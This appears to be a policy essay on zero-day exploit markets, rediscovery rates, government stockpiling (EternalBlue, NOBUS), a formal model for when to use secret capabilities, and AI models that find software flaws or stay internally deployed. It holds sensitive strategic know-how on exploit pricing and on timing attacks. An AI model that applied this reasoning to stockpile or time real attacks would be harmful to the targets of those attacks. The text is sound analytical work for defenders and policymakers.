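A zero-day is most useful against careful targets. An attacker can often get into a badly run network through a flaw that the software's maker fixed months ago, because nobody installed the fix. An organisation that installs every fix on the day it appears has closed those ways in, but it is still exposed to a zero-day because no fix exists yet. The same flaw is present wherever the software runs, so one discovery can give an attacker access to many networks.

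After finding a flaw, someone still has to build an exploit that works reliably on the software versions that targets run. One group whose products governments use let Ablon and Bogart, two researchers at the American research institute RAND, examine its records. They report in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) that the group typically took about three weeks to turn a usable flaw into a finished exploit, though the slowest took more than two and a half years.

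A fix ends the advantage, even if it is accidental. Programmers who rewrite old code sometimes remove a flaw they never knew was there. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that code changes disable more of their exploits than *rediscovery*, in which someone else independently finds the same flaw. But a flaw in a product that its maker has abandoned can remain exploitable for as long as anyone runs the product.

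### Finders, brokers and buyers

Someone who finds a flaw can report it to the maker, sell it to a government or sell it to criminals. People in the trade call these the white, grey and black markets. Many makers pay rewards, known as bug bounties, for reports. Government buyers tend to pay more, but they want a finished exploit, and few people can produce a good one. Estimates given to Ablon and Bogart put the number of such people worldwide at between 300 and 3,000.

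Brokers buy flaws from the people who find them and resell them, often to governments, without telling the software's maker. Both sides have to trust the broker, because nobody can tell from the outside whether he has sold the same flaw twice. One team told Ablon and Bogart that brokers had resold its exploits to several buyers, and that in another case a broker had shared an exploit with his own partners. Each additional user makes it more likely that a victim will notice an attack and report the flaw, so buyers generally demand exclusivity.

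Payment often depends on the flaw staying unknown. Some developers lease their exploits, typically for two years with an option to renew, and a customer has little reason to renew the lease on an exploit that no longer works. Other buyers pay in instalments. According to emails stolen from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team in 2015, it bought an exploit for Adobe's Flash player from a Russian developer for $45,000, spread over three months. A buyer can stop such payments if the software's maker fixes the flaw before the last instalment. These terms give sellers a reason to keep the flaw secret, though not for ever. One team said it liked its flaws to become unusable after about 18 months, preferably through changes to the code, so that it could sell its customers new ones.

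Suppliers may hold part of a government's stockpile. Some buyers have internal limits on how many flaws they can keep for each system, so they pay a developer to hold an exploit until they want it. A government's report of how many flaws it holds could therefore be accurate but lower than the number it could use.

### Prices and yearly counts

The highest advertised prices are for tools that take over a phone remotely without any action by its owner. In 2015 the broker Zerodium offered up to $1 million for tools to hack an iPhone, and in 2018 its competitor Crowdfense offered $3 million, according to *New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools that can hack any smartphone*, a news report from August 2025. The startup in the headline, Advanced Security Solutions, offered the same $20 million that the Russian broker Operation Zero had advertised in 2023. ForkLog reports that Crowdfense's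 2026 price list went up to $7 million for iPhone tools and $5 million for Android tools.

These advertised prices can overstate or understate what a flaw sells for. The head of Operation Zero said his rivals probably paid more than their out-of-date lists suggested, according to SecurityWeek. One firm told Ablon and Bogart that it charged three to five times what Zerodium's list offered in 2016. But a huge offer is a cheap way for an unknown broker to get attention, and the price usually covers a chain of several flaws. Phones have become harder to break into, so an attacker needs more flaws for the same result.

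The white market can't match the highest prices offered elsewhere. ForkLog puts Google's bug bounties for the whole of 2025 at about $17 million, less than the $20 million offered for a single set of tools. The largest bounty Google had paid by 2022 was $605,000, for a chain of five flaws in Android.

Google's security researchers know of 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. In *Look What You Made Us Patch* (2026), Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues attribute more of the 2025 cases to commercial surveillance vendors than to states' own espionage groups, for the first time since Google began counting. These vendors sell ready-made spyware, so a customer can use a zero-day without employing anyone able to find one. Groups linked to China used at least ten zero-days, and financially motivated groups used nine. One gang may have been breaking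 into companies through Oracle's business software as early as 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a fix, and later emailed executives to extort money.

The count includes only zero-days that somebody caught. All 90 now have fixes, so the count, like a list of exposed codebreaking secrets, leaves out the ones that still work. Browser flaws fell to less than a tenth of the total. Charrier and colleagues think that browsers have become safer and that attackers have become better at hiding, but they can't work out from the count how much of the fall is due to each.

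### How long a flaw stays secret

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure this, and they are often cited against each other.

Ablon and Bogart had data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The group that supplied them had withheld another 20 to 30 as too sensitive. Some of its staff had worked for governments, so the collection is a reasonable stand-in for what a capable state might hold. The researchers checked which flaws had since become public. For the 127 exploits with a known starting date and a clear fate, they estimated an average life of 6.9 years, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Many were still secret when the study ended, so the average depends on the assumption that the risk of discovery stays constant.

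Researchers measured rediscovery by imagining an owner who checks a stockpile of unknown software flaws once a year and throws out any that have become public. In the median year, the owner would throw out 5.76% of the stockpile. The share that had become public was under 1% when the owner checked every 90 days, and 40% when the owner cleared nothing out for 14 years.

In the other study, *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used software makers' own records to collect 2,679 reports of mostly serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when two parties reported it before the public fix. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

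The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported that their first version, published in July 2017, gave 15% to 20% within a year. They revised that figure after finding that some of Chrome's duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system, or a single person, reporting the same flaw repeatedly. They also dropped the July version's calculation that flaws kept by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Nobody outside the government knew enough about its stockpile to support that calculation.

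Most of the difference between the studies comes from what they counted. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public also found flaws that professionals had chosen for use in attacks. Herr and colleagues studied flaws reported to the software's maker and counted a duplicate when any two finders reported the same one, even if the two were Google's testing system and an outsider. Less serious flaws seem more likely to be found more than once. The bug-bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had more than one finder, compared with 28.1% in the next category down. If serious flaws are harder to find, and those in a state's arsenal harder still, other people should find the arsenal's flaws less often.

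The Harvard study also misses rediscoveries made after a fix is released, because hardly anyone reports the flaw again by then. It misses some earlier ones too. Two teams found Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. More than 60% of the recorded duplicates for Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. These flaws may have been easy to find, or several people may have been looking at the same code. In either case, we would learn little from them about a flaw that has already stayed hidden for three years.

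Neither study could observe a rival finding the same flaw and keeping it secret, which is what worries a government most. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raised this objection to the RAND figures soon after they appeared. A public report is at best a stand-in for a secret discovery, since people who report flaws publicly may have different skills and look in different places from those who keep them secret.

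Subject to those cautions, if a share *r* of the stockpile becomes public each year, the chance that a given flaw is still private after *n* years is (1 − *r*)^*n*.

| Share becoming public each year | Private after 1 year | Private after 5 years | Private after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| 15% | 85% | 44% | 20% |

Someone who keeps a flaw for five years will probably still be the only one who knows about it at the lower rate, but probably not at the higher rate.

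But the 75% is too optimistic by RAND's own data, in which half the exploits were dead after 5.07 years. One reason is that 5.7% is a median, so very bad years hardly affect it. Suppose a stockpile loses 0%, 3%, 6%, 20% and 30% in five successive years. Losing the median 6% every year would leave 73% of the stockpile, but only 51% survives. The yearly figure also includes flaws of uncertain status and flaws that disappeared when code was rewritten, both of which the survival analysis left out.

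If flaws have an average life of 6.9 years and face constant risk, about 13.5% are lost each year, which is much closer to the Harvard figures than the well-known 5.7% is. The match is partly luck, because the two teams counted so differently. Still, anyone planning to keep a flaw for five years would do better to assume even odds that it will last than three in four.

### "Nobody but us"

The NSA uses the phrase "nobody but us", or NOBUS, for flaws that look safe to keep secret. Michael Hayden, a former director, explained in 2013 that if exploiting a weakness takes acres of supercomputers, the agency can assume that its rivals cannot do it, and the agency need not feel obliged to get the weakness fixed.

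The back door in Dual_EC_DRBG came close to the "nobody but us" ideal, because using it took a secret number that only the designer was likely to have. Most software flaws have no such protection. Finding one may take rare skill, but anyone with a copy of the exploit can then use it. Exclusive use of an ordinary zero-day therefore depends on nobody else finding the flaw or stealing the exploit.

The US government makes these bets through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a review among agencies that dates from about 2010. In 2014 Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, published some of the questions officials ask in the review, which Ablon and Bogart reproduce. Officials consider how widely the vulnerable system is used in the economy and in critical infrastructure, how much harm an enemy could do with the flaw, and whether the government would notice if someone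 else were exploiting it. They also consider how badly they need the intelligence, whether they could get it another way, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether the government could use the flaw briefly before disclosing it.

A charter published in November 2017 set out the process more formally. Agencies weigh the needs of defence against those of intelligence, police and military work, and consider relations with companies and other countries. If they can't agree, they vote. Each year they reconsider every flaw they have kept secret. In 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process but did not say how many it kept, so the public can't work out how often it chooses secrecy.

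The charter also exempts flaws that the government has promised a supplier or foreign partner not to disclose. This matters because exclusivity and secrecy are normal terms in the grey market. In 2016 the FBI reportedly paid about $1 million for a way into a locked iPhone. It then said it had not bought the technical details and so had nothing to submit for review.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the file-sharing part of Windows. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and valued the intelligence it produced very highly. After learning of a theft, the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

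On 12 May a ransomware program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread by itself between computers. It reached more than 200,000 machines in some 150 countries, and British hospitals had to turn patients away. NotPetya followed in June and wiped data at companies around the world. One American estimate put the damage at $10 billion. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. In *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, Herr and Schneier (2017) drew the lesson that a government's enemies can also use the flaws it uses for spying if those flaws go unpatched.

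The NSA may have been reasonable to keep EternalBlue on the assumption that nobody else would find the flaw. It had EternalBlue for over five years, and no public evidence has emerged that anyone else found the flaw independently in that time. But Herr and colleagues noted that someone else had already found and used one of the five serious flaws in the leaked collection, though they warned against reading much into so small a sample. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used a version of another tool from the collection in 2016, a year before the leak. Symantec thought the group might have copied it after seeing the NSA use it.

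The rediscovery rate leaves out theft and copying. The published question from 2014 also left them out, because it was only about someone else discovering the flaw. The 2017 charter, written after WannaCry, covers whether adversaries might discover a flaw or learn of it in some other way.

Supporters of keeping flaws can point out that a fix was available before both attacks, that WannaCry's victims had failed to install it, and that attackers can learn from any fix where the flaw was. These points are true, but if the fix had been released in 2012, users would have had five years to install it instead of two months. The NSA, however, would have lost five years of intelligence, whose value outsiders cannot judge. EternalBlue suggests that how well an agency can guard its secrets matters as much as how hard they are to rediscover, though it does not prove that a government should disclose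 everything.

### The theft at Trenchant

Suppliers have the same problem. Peter Williams, an Australian who had once worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, was general manager of Trenchant, the part of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to selling eight exploit components to Operation Zero, a broker that claims to resell to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). He took material over about three years, and the broker paid him in cryptocurrency.

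In February 2026 a judge in Washington sentenced the former general manager of a US defense contractor to 87 months in prison. He also had to forfeit $1.3 million, along with cryptocurrency, a house, watches and jewellery, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager of U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The US Treasury announced sanctions on Operation Zero the same day. TechNadu reports that court documents described tools that could reach millions of computers and devices.

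The sale is rare evidence of what a broker actually pays, rather than what it advertises. The $1.3 million comes to about $160,000 for each of the eight components, from a firm that advertised $20 million for a complete phone exploit. Components are worth less than complete exploits, and stolen ones usually sell for less. The Justice Department estimated the contractor's loss at $35 million, according to CyberScoop. Such a sale would not count as rediscovery in either 2017 study, and it need not make the flaws public, so Trenchant's customers could have gone on believing that nobody else had the tools.

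Exploits also change hands after their first owners have used them, so a buyer who pays for exclusivity can't be sure of getting it. In March 2026, Google's researchers described an "active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits" after tracing a kit for hacking iPhones to several different groups. CyberScoop reports that the security company iVerify had some evidence that the kit had leaked from the US government. The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) described a different iPhone exploit chain that several spyware vendors and suspected state groups had used since at least November 2025.

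### What AI discovery does to the numbers

Both rediscovery studies cover a period when people searched for flaws with some help from fairly simple automatic tools. AI models now do much of this work, and they could shorten the life of a stockpile while making it easier to refill.

Start with the number of searchers. If each of *n* rivals has an independent chance *q* of finding a given flaw in a year, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

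1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If six rivals each have a 1% chance per year of finding a given flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 5.9% a year, close to RAND's figure. With fifty such rivals, the chance rises to 39%, and only 8% of flaws stay private for five years. These inputs are invented, but cheap AI models plausibly raise both the number of rivals (*n*) and each rival's chance of finding the flaw (*q*).

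Evidence suggests that AI models capable of finding software flaws are becoming cheaper. In August 2026, the security company XBOW found that mid-priced and freely downloadable models could largely handle moderately complex hacking tasks that such models had struggled with six months earlier. In *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026), Johnson quotes XBOW's head of AI saying that because these models cost less, users can run them for longer and sometimes get better results than with the best models. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found thousands of serious flaws and said it expected such abilities to spread before long.

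The formula assumes that rivals search independently, which is doubtful for AI. In an Anthropic experiment that Johnson describes, AI agents (models working through a task by themselves) often acted alike where different people would have varied more. If they also search for flaws in similar ways, fifty copies of one model will cover less ground than fifty human teams, and one copy is quite likely to find what another has found. A flaw found by a widely available model would then be a poor candidate for "nobody but us", while one that such models consistently overlook might last for years.

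One case from 2026 looks like rediscovery. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google described the first attacker it had identified with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI produced. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google discovered it first and thinks this may have prevented the attack. A single case can't establish a rate. Google's yearly counts show no sign of a surge through 2025, but they predate the models of 2026.

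An actor whose flaws stop working sooner can try to find new ones faster. In a steady state, the number of working flaws in a stockpile equals the number added each year multiplied by their average life in years. A team that adds twelve a year and keeps them for an average of 6.9 years has about 83. If the average life falls to one year, the stockpile shrinks to twelve unless the team finds about 83 a year, roughly seven times as many as before.

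An increase of that size no longer seems far-fetched. Johnson reports that Anthropic set two of its models to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents that worked separately found 21 flaws, while agents that coordinated found 266, nearly thirteen times as many. The coordinated agents also used more tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), 27 million compared with 6.5 million. An attacker would still have to turn a flaw into an exploit, and the first search of a project probably picks up the easiest flaws. Defenders can run the same search and fix what it finds.

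A better model helps most if it finds flaws that other people's models miss. XBOW's tests give an idea of how many such flaws there might be. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws in the tests, and its successor, GPT-5.5, missed 10%. If GPT-5.5 also caught everything GPT-5 did, then only GPT-5.5 caught the remaining 30%. Someone who had GPT-5.5 while everyone else had GPT-5 could have built a stockpile from that 30% and worried little about others finding the same flaws.

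Flaws found by an unreleased model would be safe only until others got a comparable model, and then many of them would be at risk at once. RAND's estimate of a 6.9-year average life assumes that each flaw faces a steady risk, independent of the others. A government deciding which of the model's flaws to keep would instead need to estimate how many months remain before its rivals can run a model as good.

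## When a secret lead is used, held back or revealed

The owner of a secret capability has to decide when to use it. Each use may reveal it, because the target may notice and fix the weakness. But if the owner waits, someone else may find the same weakness, or the target may replace the system, and then the capability expires unused.

Cracked codes, double agents, spies and new weapons all pose this problem, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod argued in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979). He illustrated it with a dice game in which the player pays to stay in while waiting for a good roll. A player who accepts the first roll, whatever it is, makes $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better raises the average to $8.25, but a player who holds out for a six loses $3, because the waiting costs more than the six pays. (These averages match a charge of $3.50 per roll and a prize of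 $3 for each point on the die.)

The best policy in the game is to ignore any roll below a certain threshold and take any roll at or above it. Axelrod proved that a threshold policy is also best in his general model, where each day's situation is independent of the previous day's. A threshold may not be best if one situation tends to lead to another.

### Stakes, stealth and persistence

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) adapted the model to secret ways into computer systems. The *stakes* are what the owner would gain by using the capability now. The owner knows today's stakes but only how likely each level is next year. *Stealth*, written *S*, is the chance that the capability still works next year if the owner uses it now. *Persistence*, *P*, is the chance that it still works next year if the owner doesn't. A discount factor, *w*, makes later gains count for less, so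 with *w* = 0.9 a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today.

Suppose the owner uses the capability whenever the stakes reach a threshold *T*. Let *p* be the chance that they do in a given year, and *G* the average gain when they do. The value *V* of owning the capability is then

*V* = *p*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *p*)*wPV*.

The first part covers the years when the owner uses it, collects *G* and may still have it afterwards. The second covers the years of waiting. Solving for *V* gives

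*V* = *pG* / [1 − *wP* + *pw*(*P* − *S*)].

In this example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, with *w* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.1, so the capability rarely survives use. The table compares a lead that is likely to last if unused (*P* = 0.95) with one that is likely to expire soon even if unused (*P* = 0.4).

| Use it on a roll of at least | Value if *P* = 0.95 | Value if *P* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
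| 1 | 3.846 | 3.846 |
| 2 | 4.260 | **3.854** |
| 3 | 4.580 | 3.659 |
| 4 | **4.739** | 3.226 |
| 5 | 4.583 | 2.511 |
| 6 | 3.670 | 1.460 |

The owner of the durable lead should wait until the stakes are at least four, while the owner of the expiring lead should use it whenever they are at least two. Using a lead now is worth *s* + *wSV*, where *s* is the stakes, and waiting is worth *wPV*. Using it is therefore better when *s* exceeds *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*, the future value that the owner gives up. This threshold is 3.63 for the durable lead and 1.04 for the expiring one, so stakes of one are only just too low to justify using the expiring lead.

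The expiring lead has a five-in-six chance of being used in the first year, and the durable one has a one-in-two chance. The average gain from each use is 4 for the expiring lead and 5 for the durable one. So actors tend to use a lead sooner, and for a smaller gain, when it is about to expire. Defenders often affect how long a lead will last. For example, a software maker that announces it will replace a component next year shortens the life of every secret flaw in the old one, which gives the holders of those flaws a reason to use them before the change.

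A flaw with a persistence of 0.95 lasts about twenty years on average, and one with a persistence of 0.4 lasts just over one. The exploits that RAND studied lasted 6.9 years on average, which corresponds to a persistence of about 0.87. At that level the best threshold is still a four, though a three is almost as good.

Rare but enormous stakes make waiting more attractive. If the six faces of the die represent stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of the durable lead should wait for a five or a six. Axelrod and Iliev think international politics looks like this, since the biggest events matter far more than typical ones. A criminal who sells stolen card numbers faces much the same stakes every day, so he should use his lead immediately and keep using it for as long as it works.

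A defender can't conclude much from a quiet period if the likely attacker is a state with a durable lead. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate, because the attacker may be saving its best capability for something more important. Axelrod similarly argued in a 1979 paper that leaders may become overconfident in their predictions of an opponent just as the stakes become large.

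### How well the model fits real cases

Axelrod and Iliev tried the model on four cases. The best known is Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It relied on four zero-days, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers also hid it well. It damaged machines in short bursts, showed the operators normal readings, and escaped detection for 17 months. In the model, low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favour early use, and the attackers seem to have used it early.

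Axelrod and Iliev's example of bad timing comes from trade. In September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, China stopped exporting rare earths, which electronics makers need and of which it supplied 97% of world exports. Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev concluded in 2014 that China had lost the ability to apply such pressure again and should have saved it for something bigger. But the advantage survived use much better than they had assumed. China kept its dominance, and in 2025 it restricted rare-earth exports again, which disrupted manufacturers abroad. The advantage was also hardly a secret, since China's market share was public and other countries had underestimated only its willingness to use it in 2010.

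These cases are a weak test of the model, because nobody measured stealth, persistence or stakes separately from the decisions they are supposed to explain. The model could therefore be made to fit almost any date. For example, China's army spied on foreign companies when the stakes were fairly low, and Axelrod and Iliev suggest that its tools had low persistence or that it expected high stealth against some targets.

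Paulson and Griffin argue in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* that every situation looks high-stakes in a polarised political climate. An official who rates the stakes at five or six every week has no useful threshold. Paulson and Griffin also object that tomorrow's stakes depend on today's, and that the formula leaves out damage from exposure, such as the harm to relations with Germany after the alleged American bugging of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone became known. Axelrod and Iliev discuss such losses in their account of Stuxnet, but only as part of calculating the immediate gain.

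Paulson and Griffin's replacement for the original formula also has problems. In the version where gains and losses stay constant or change at a steady rate, the owner should either use the capability immediately or never use it, because there is no special occasion to wait for. In another version the gains rise and fall at random, but Paulson and Griffin pick the best date for each simulated history after seeing all of it, which no real owner can do. Although the original formula's exact thresholds deserve little trust outside a dice game, it is still the better guide to whether an owner should lean toward using the capability or waiting.

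### Acting on Enigma messages

Codebreakers risk exposure when somebody acts on a message they have read. If bombers fly straight to a convoy that no aircraft has spotted, the enemy may start to wonder whether its ciphers have been broken.

British rules for handling "Ultra", the code word for intelligence from the enemy's most secure ciphers, were meant to prevent this. The U.S. War Department (1943) accepted them in an agreement with Britain's codebreakers. Commanders could attack a ship or position that Ultra had revealed only after sending out air or land reconnaissance, so that the enemy could attribute the attack to that. Orders to lower units could never give the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation, in case the enemy captured the orders. Officers briefing pilots could include only details that might have come from another source, such as reconnaissance.

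The U.S. War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944) applied similar rules in Asia and the Pacific. Officers were to credit the information to another source whenever practicable. A theatre commander could release facts about how enemy forces were organised once enough time had passed for the enemy to assume that the Allies had learned them some other way.

In the model, a cover source raises stealth (*S*). If sending a reconnaissance plane raises *S* from 0.1 to 0.8 in the durable case (the figures are invented), the best threshold falls from four to two and the value of the lead rises from 4.7 to 12.9. The flight takes few resources compared with that gain. Good cover lets an owner use a secret more often and on less important occasions.

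The rules also set a crude threshold. A "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify "any risk" of compromising the source. Read literally, this is stricter than the formula, which accepts some risk when the stakes are high enough. The strictness makes sense because many commanders shared one secret, and according to the British rules, losing it would harm operations on every front. A commander free to choose would probably have set his threshold too low, because he would get all the credit for sinking a convoy while commanders on other fronts shared the loss.

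On the night of 14 November 1940, about 300 German bombers attacked Coventry and killed 507 civilians. According to a famous story, Winston Churchill knew from Enigma messages that Coventry was the target and left it undefended so as not to reveal that Britain could read Enigma. McIver (2002), in *Myth*, traces the claim to F. W. Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret*, the 1974 book that made the Enigma secret famous, and to books by Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson.

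Historians reject the claim that Britain deliberately sacrificed Coventry. In 1979 Axelrod already cited two who disputed it, Michael Howard and David Kahn. Gilbert (2008), Churchill's official biographer, went through the records of those days. Decrypts on 12 November showed that a big raid was coming, under the code name Moonlight Sonata, but did not identify the target. Air intelligence listed five possible targets, all in London or the south-east. On the afternoon of the 14th, Churchill was being driven to the country when he read a new intelligence report and turned back because he expected an attack on London. He spent the night on the Air Ministry roof waiting for it.

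When German radio beams finally revealed that Coventry was the target, the Air Ministry sent bombers against the airfields the raiders were expected to use, kept fighters over the city, and called in fire engines from the surrounding area. Coventry had also received more anti-aircraft guns after Churchill ordered its defences strengthened a week earlier. Gilbert wrote this account for a magazine for Churchill's admirers, but he cites Air Ministry and Cabinet papers and the diary of a private secretary who was there.

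The supposed dilemma is even less plausible because a German pilot shot down on 9 November had told his interrogators that Coventry and Birmingham would soon face a "colossal raid". Intelligence analysts doubted him. If Churchill had known the target from Enigma, he could have defended Coventry openly and let the Germans blame the pilot.

### When showing a capability pays

A secret capability can win a war, but it can't deter anyone from starting one. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its example from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the country is attacked. The machine works, but it deters nobody because the Soviets haven't yet told anyone about it.

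Secrecy can also make deterrence more likely to fail. If each side has strengths that the other can't see, both may expect to do better in a war than they would. Austin Long explains this in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast about the article he wrote with Brendan Green. Telling the rival about the capability may not help, because the rival may not believe it, and proving it may show the rival which weakness to fix.

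Green and Long argue that a state can gain by revealing some capabilities, depending on whether it has other ways to do the same job and how easily its rival could respond. A state should be most willing to reveal a capability that it could replace and that its rival would struggle to counter.

Their main case is the American ability to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the tracking gave the United States a warning of war that it could hardly get any other way. American officials thought the Soviets could make their submarines harder to find, so they kept the ability secret. John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy then revealed it to the Soviets, who built longer-range missiles and kept the submarines close to home, where they could protect them. The Americans needed years to recover some of what they had lost.

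By the 1980s the Americans were tracking Soviet submarines again, and this time their admirals talked about it in Congress. They had become confident that the Soviets would have great difficulty building quiet submarines, even if Moscow knew why it needed them. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim had been to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb. Long thinks the disclosures were fairly effective. The change in American behaviour fits the theory well, but the effect on Moscow is harder to establish, and officials who took part have a reason to think the disclosures worked.

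In a smaller case in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted radio messages from Soviet air defence to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The United States had plenty of other intercepts, and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was unlikely to overhaul its communications quickly.

Timing matters for revealing a capability as well as for using it. Long says that in a major war a state will just use what it has. In a crisis it can reveal a capability to make its rival back down, but the rival can then fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. He therefore thinks revealing a capability is most useful in long peacetime competition, where it can change what the rival builds. A footnote in Axelrod's 1979 paper gives another reason to use a secret this way. Important events are rare in peacetime, so a secret that may expire in any given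 year could easily expire before the next important event. Its owner may do better to use it to influence the other side's defence spending. Jensen is more favourable to disclosure in a crisis, and says a state might choose it as a substitute for military action, to make brinkmanship less risky, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

A state may also be able to show what a capability does while hiding how it works. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020), which reviews Green and Long's article, gives the example of a navy that proves it can hit ships at a certain distance but keeps the missile's technical details secret. The United States reportedly went further with stealth aircraft in the 1980s by feeding the Soviets false information about how the aircraft worked. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft.

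Revealing a secret lead works badly for codebreaking. A government that learns its cipher is broken can stop using it without knowing how anyone broke it. Even if replacing the cipher everywhere takes a decade, the government can move its most sensitive messages to another one first. An agency that proves it can break a cipher therefore loses the best material soonest, which helps explain why agencies rarely boast about their codebreaking.

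Openness does not always make rivals behave more safely, either. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to develop a dangerous military technology, where going faster means taking less care. States that learn each other's abilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, but may cut safety to win if they find they are nearly level.

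### Leaks, and abilities that survive use

A capability's persistence depends partly on how many people know about it, though the timing model treats persistence as a property of only the capability and its target. The Ultra rules restricted the messages to a short list of senior posts for this reason. But a secret that few people know is harder to use well. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many participants learn only that they should trust secret American capabilities to work. One wargamer called these capabilities "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that a weapon may disappoint in battle if nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions. Training more people helps an owner get more from a capability, but probably shortens the time the owner has it.

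Leaks also distort the calculation because the owner may not know about them. The Americans took some time to work out what Walker had given away. An owner unaware of a leak still believes that persistence is high and keeps waiting for a five or a six. Meanwhile, the rival quietly removes the weakness or, as with the exploits stolen from Trenchant, has its own copy of the exploit.

The model fits a lead in AI less well because it assumes that using a capability puts it at risk. That is true of a single zero-day, but an AI system that is unusually good at finding zero-days keeps that ability when a victim fixes one of them, so its stealth is almost as high as its persistence. If both are 0.95 in the die example, the best threshold is one, which means the owner should use the lead every year, however low the stakes. The lead is then worth about 24 instead of 4.7.

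An owner who expects competitors to have a comparable model within months also has little reason to save its lead for a crisis. Defenders planning for AI should therefore not rely on the idea that states keep their best capabilities for emergencies. The dilemma of whether to use a capability or save it still applies to individual flaws, since using one can mean losing it. But the dilemma is weaker even there, because the formula assumes that a lost capability is gone for good, and an owner who can easily find a replacement loses much less.

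Frequent use could still expose an AI lead indirectly. Flame's makers left enough mathematical evidence for an expert to recognise an unpublished method. If an actor suddenly began using a hundred new flaws a month, investigators would ask how it had found them. The actor would need an ordinary explanation, much as British commanders needed a reconnaissance plane to explain attacks guided by decrypted messages.

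## AI models that developers keep from the public

A lead in AI mostly ends when somebody else trains an equally good model, so its value depends on how long a developer can use a model that outsiders lack. Some gap is unavoidable because a developer has to test a new model before selling it. Its own staff are often using the model by then, which the industry calls *internal deployment*.

Developers also have reasons to keep a model private longer than testing requires. A very large model can be too expensive for most customers. One job described below produced about a billion tokens, which would cost $125,000 at Anthropic's list price for the model used. A model may also be able to do something dangerous that its developer doesn't yet know how to block. Or the developer may expect to earn more by using the model than by selling it, especially if it can do the work of AI researchers, whose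 time is scarce and expensive.

### How long the gap lasts

Dates are public for only a few of the models that developers have kept private. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates people's voices, in late 2022 but did not show it to the public until early 2024, and then chose not to release it widely. The primer also mentions an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That is one person's judgement, and "as capable as" is vague.

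Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave selected partners access. It released a restricted version of the model's successor to the general public in June.

The documented gaps range from about three months to more than a year. There are too few to show a trend, and they include only models that a company eventually chose to talk about.

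Developers can also keep a model from the public for longer than they keep its capabilities secret. In 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Acharya and Delaney noted that the public would not get it for months. But OpenAI had announced the result, so anyone could plan for a model that good at mathematics. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was completely hidden for only six weeks. After that, anyone who believed Anthropic could prepare for such a model, even without access to it.

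### Why the gap worries people

Stix and colleagues start from the possibility that AI will replace AI researchers. A company that could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions might make far more money by using its best model internally than by renting it out. It would also pull further ahead of its competitors, so it would have less and less reason to show them what its models could do.

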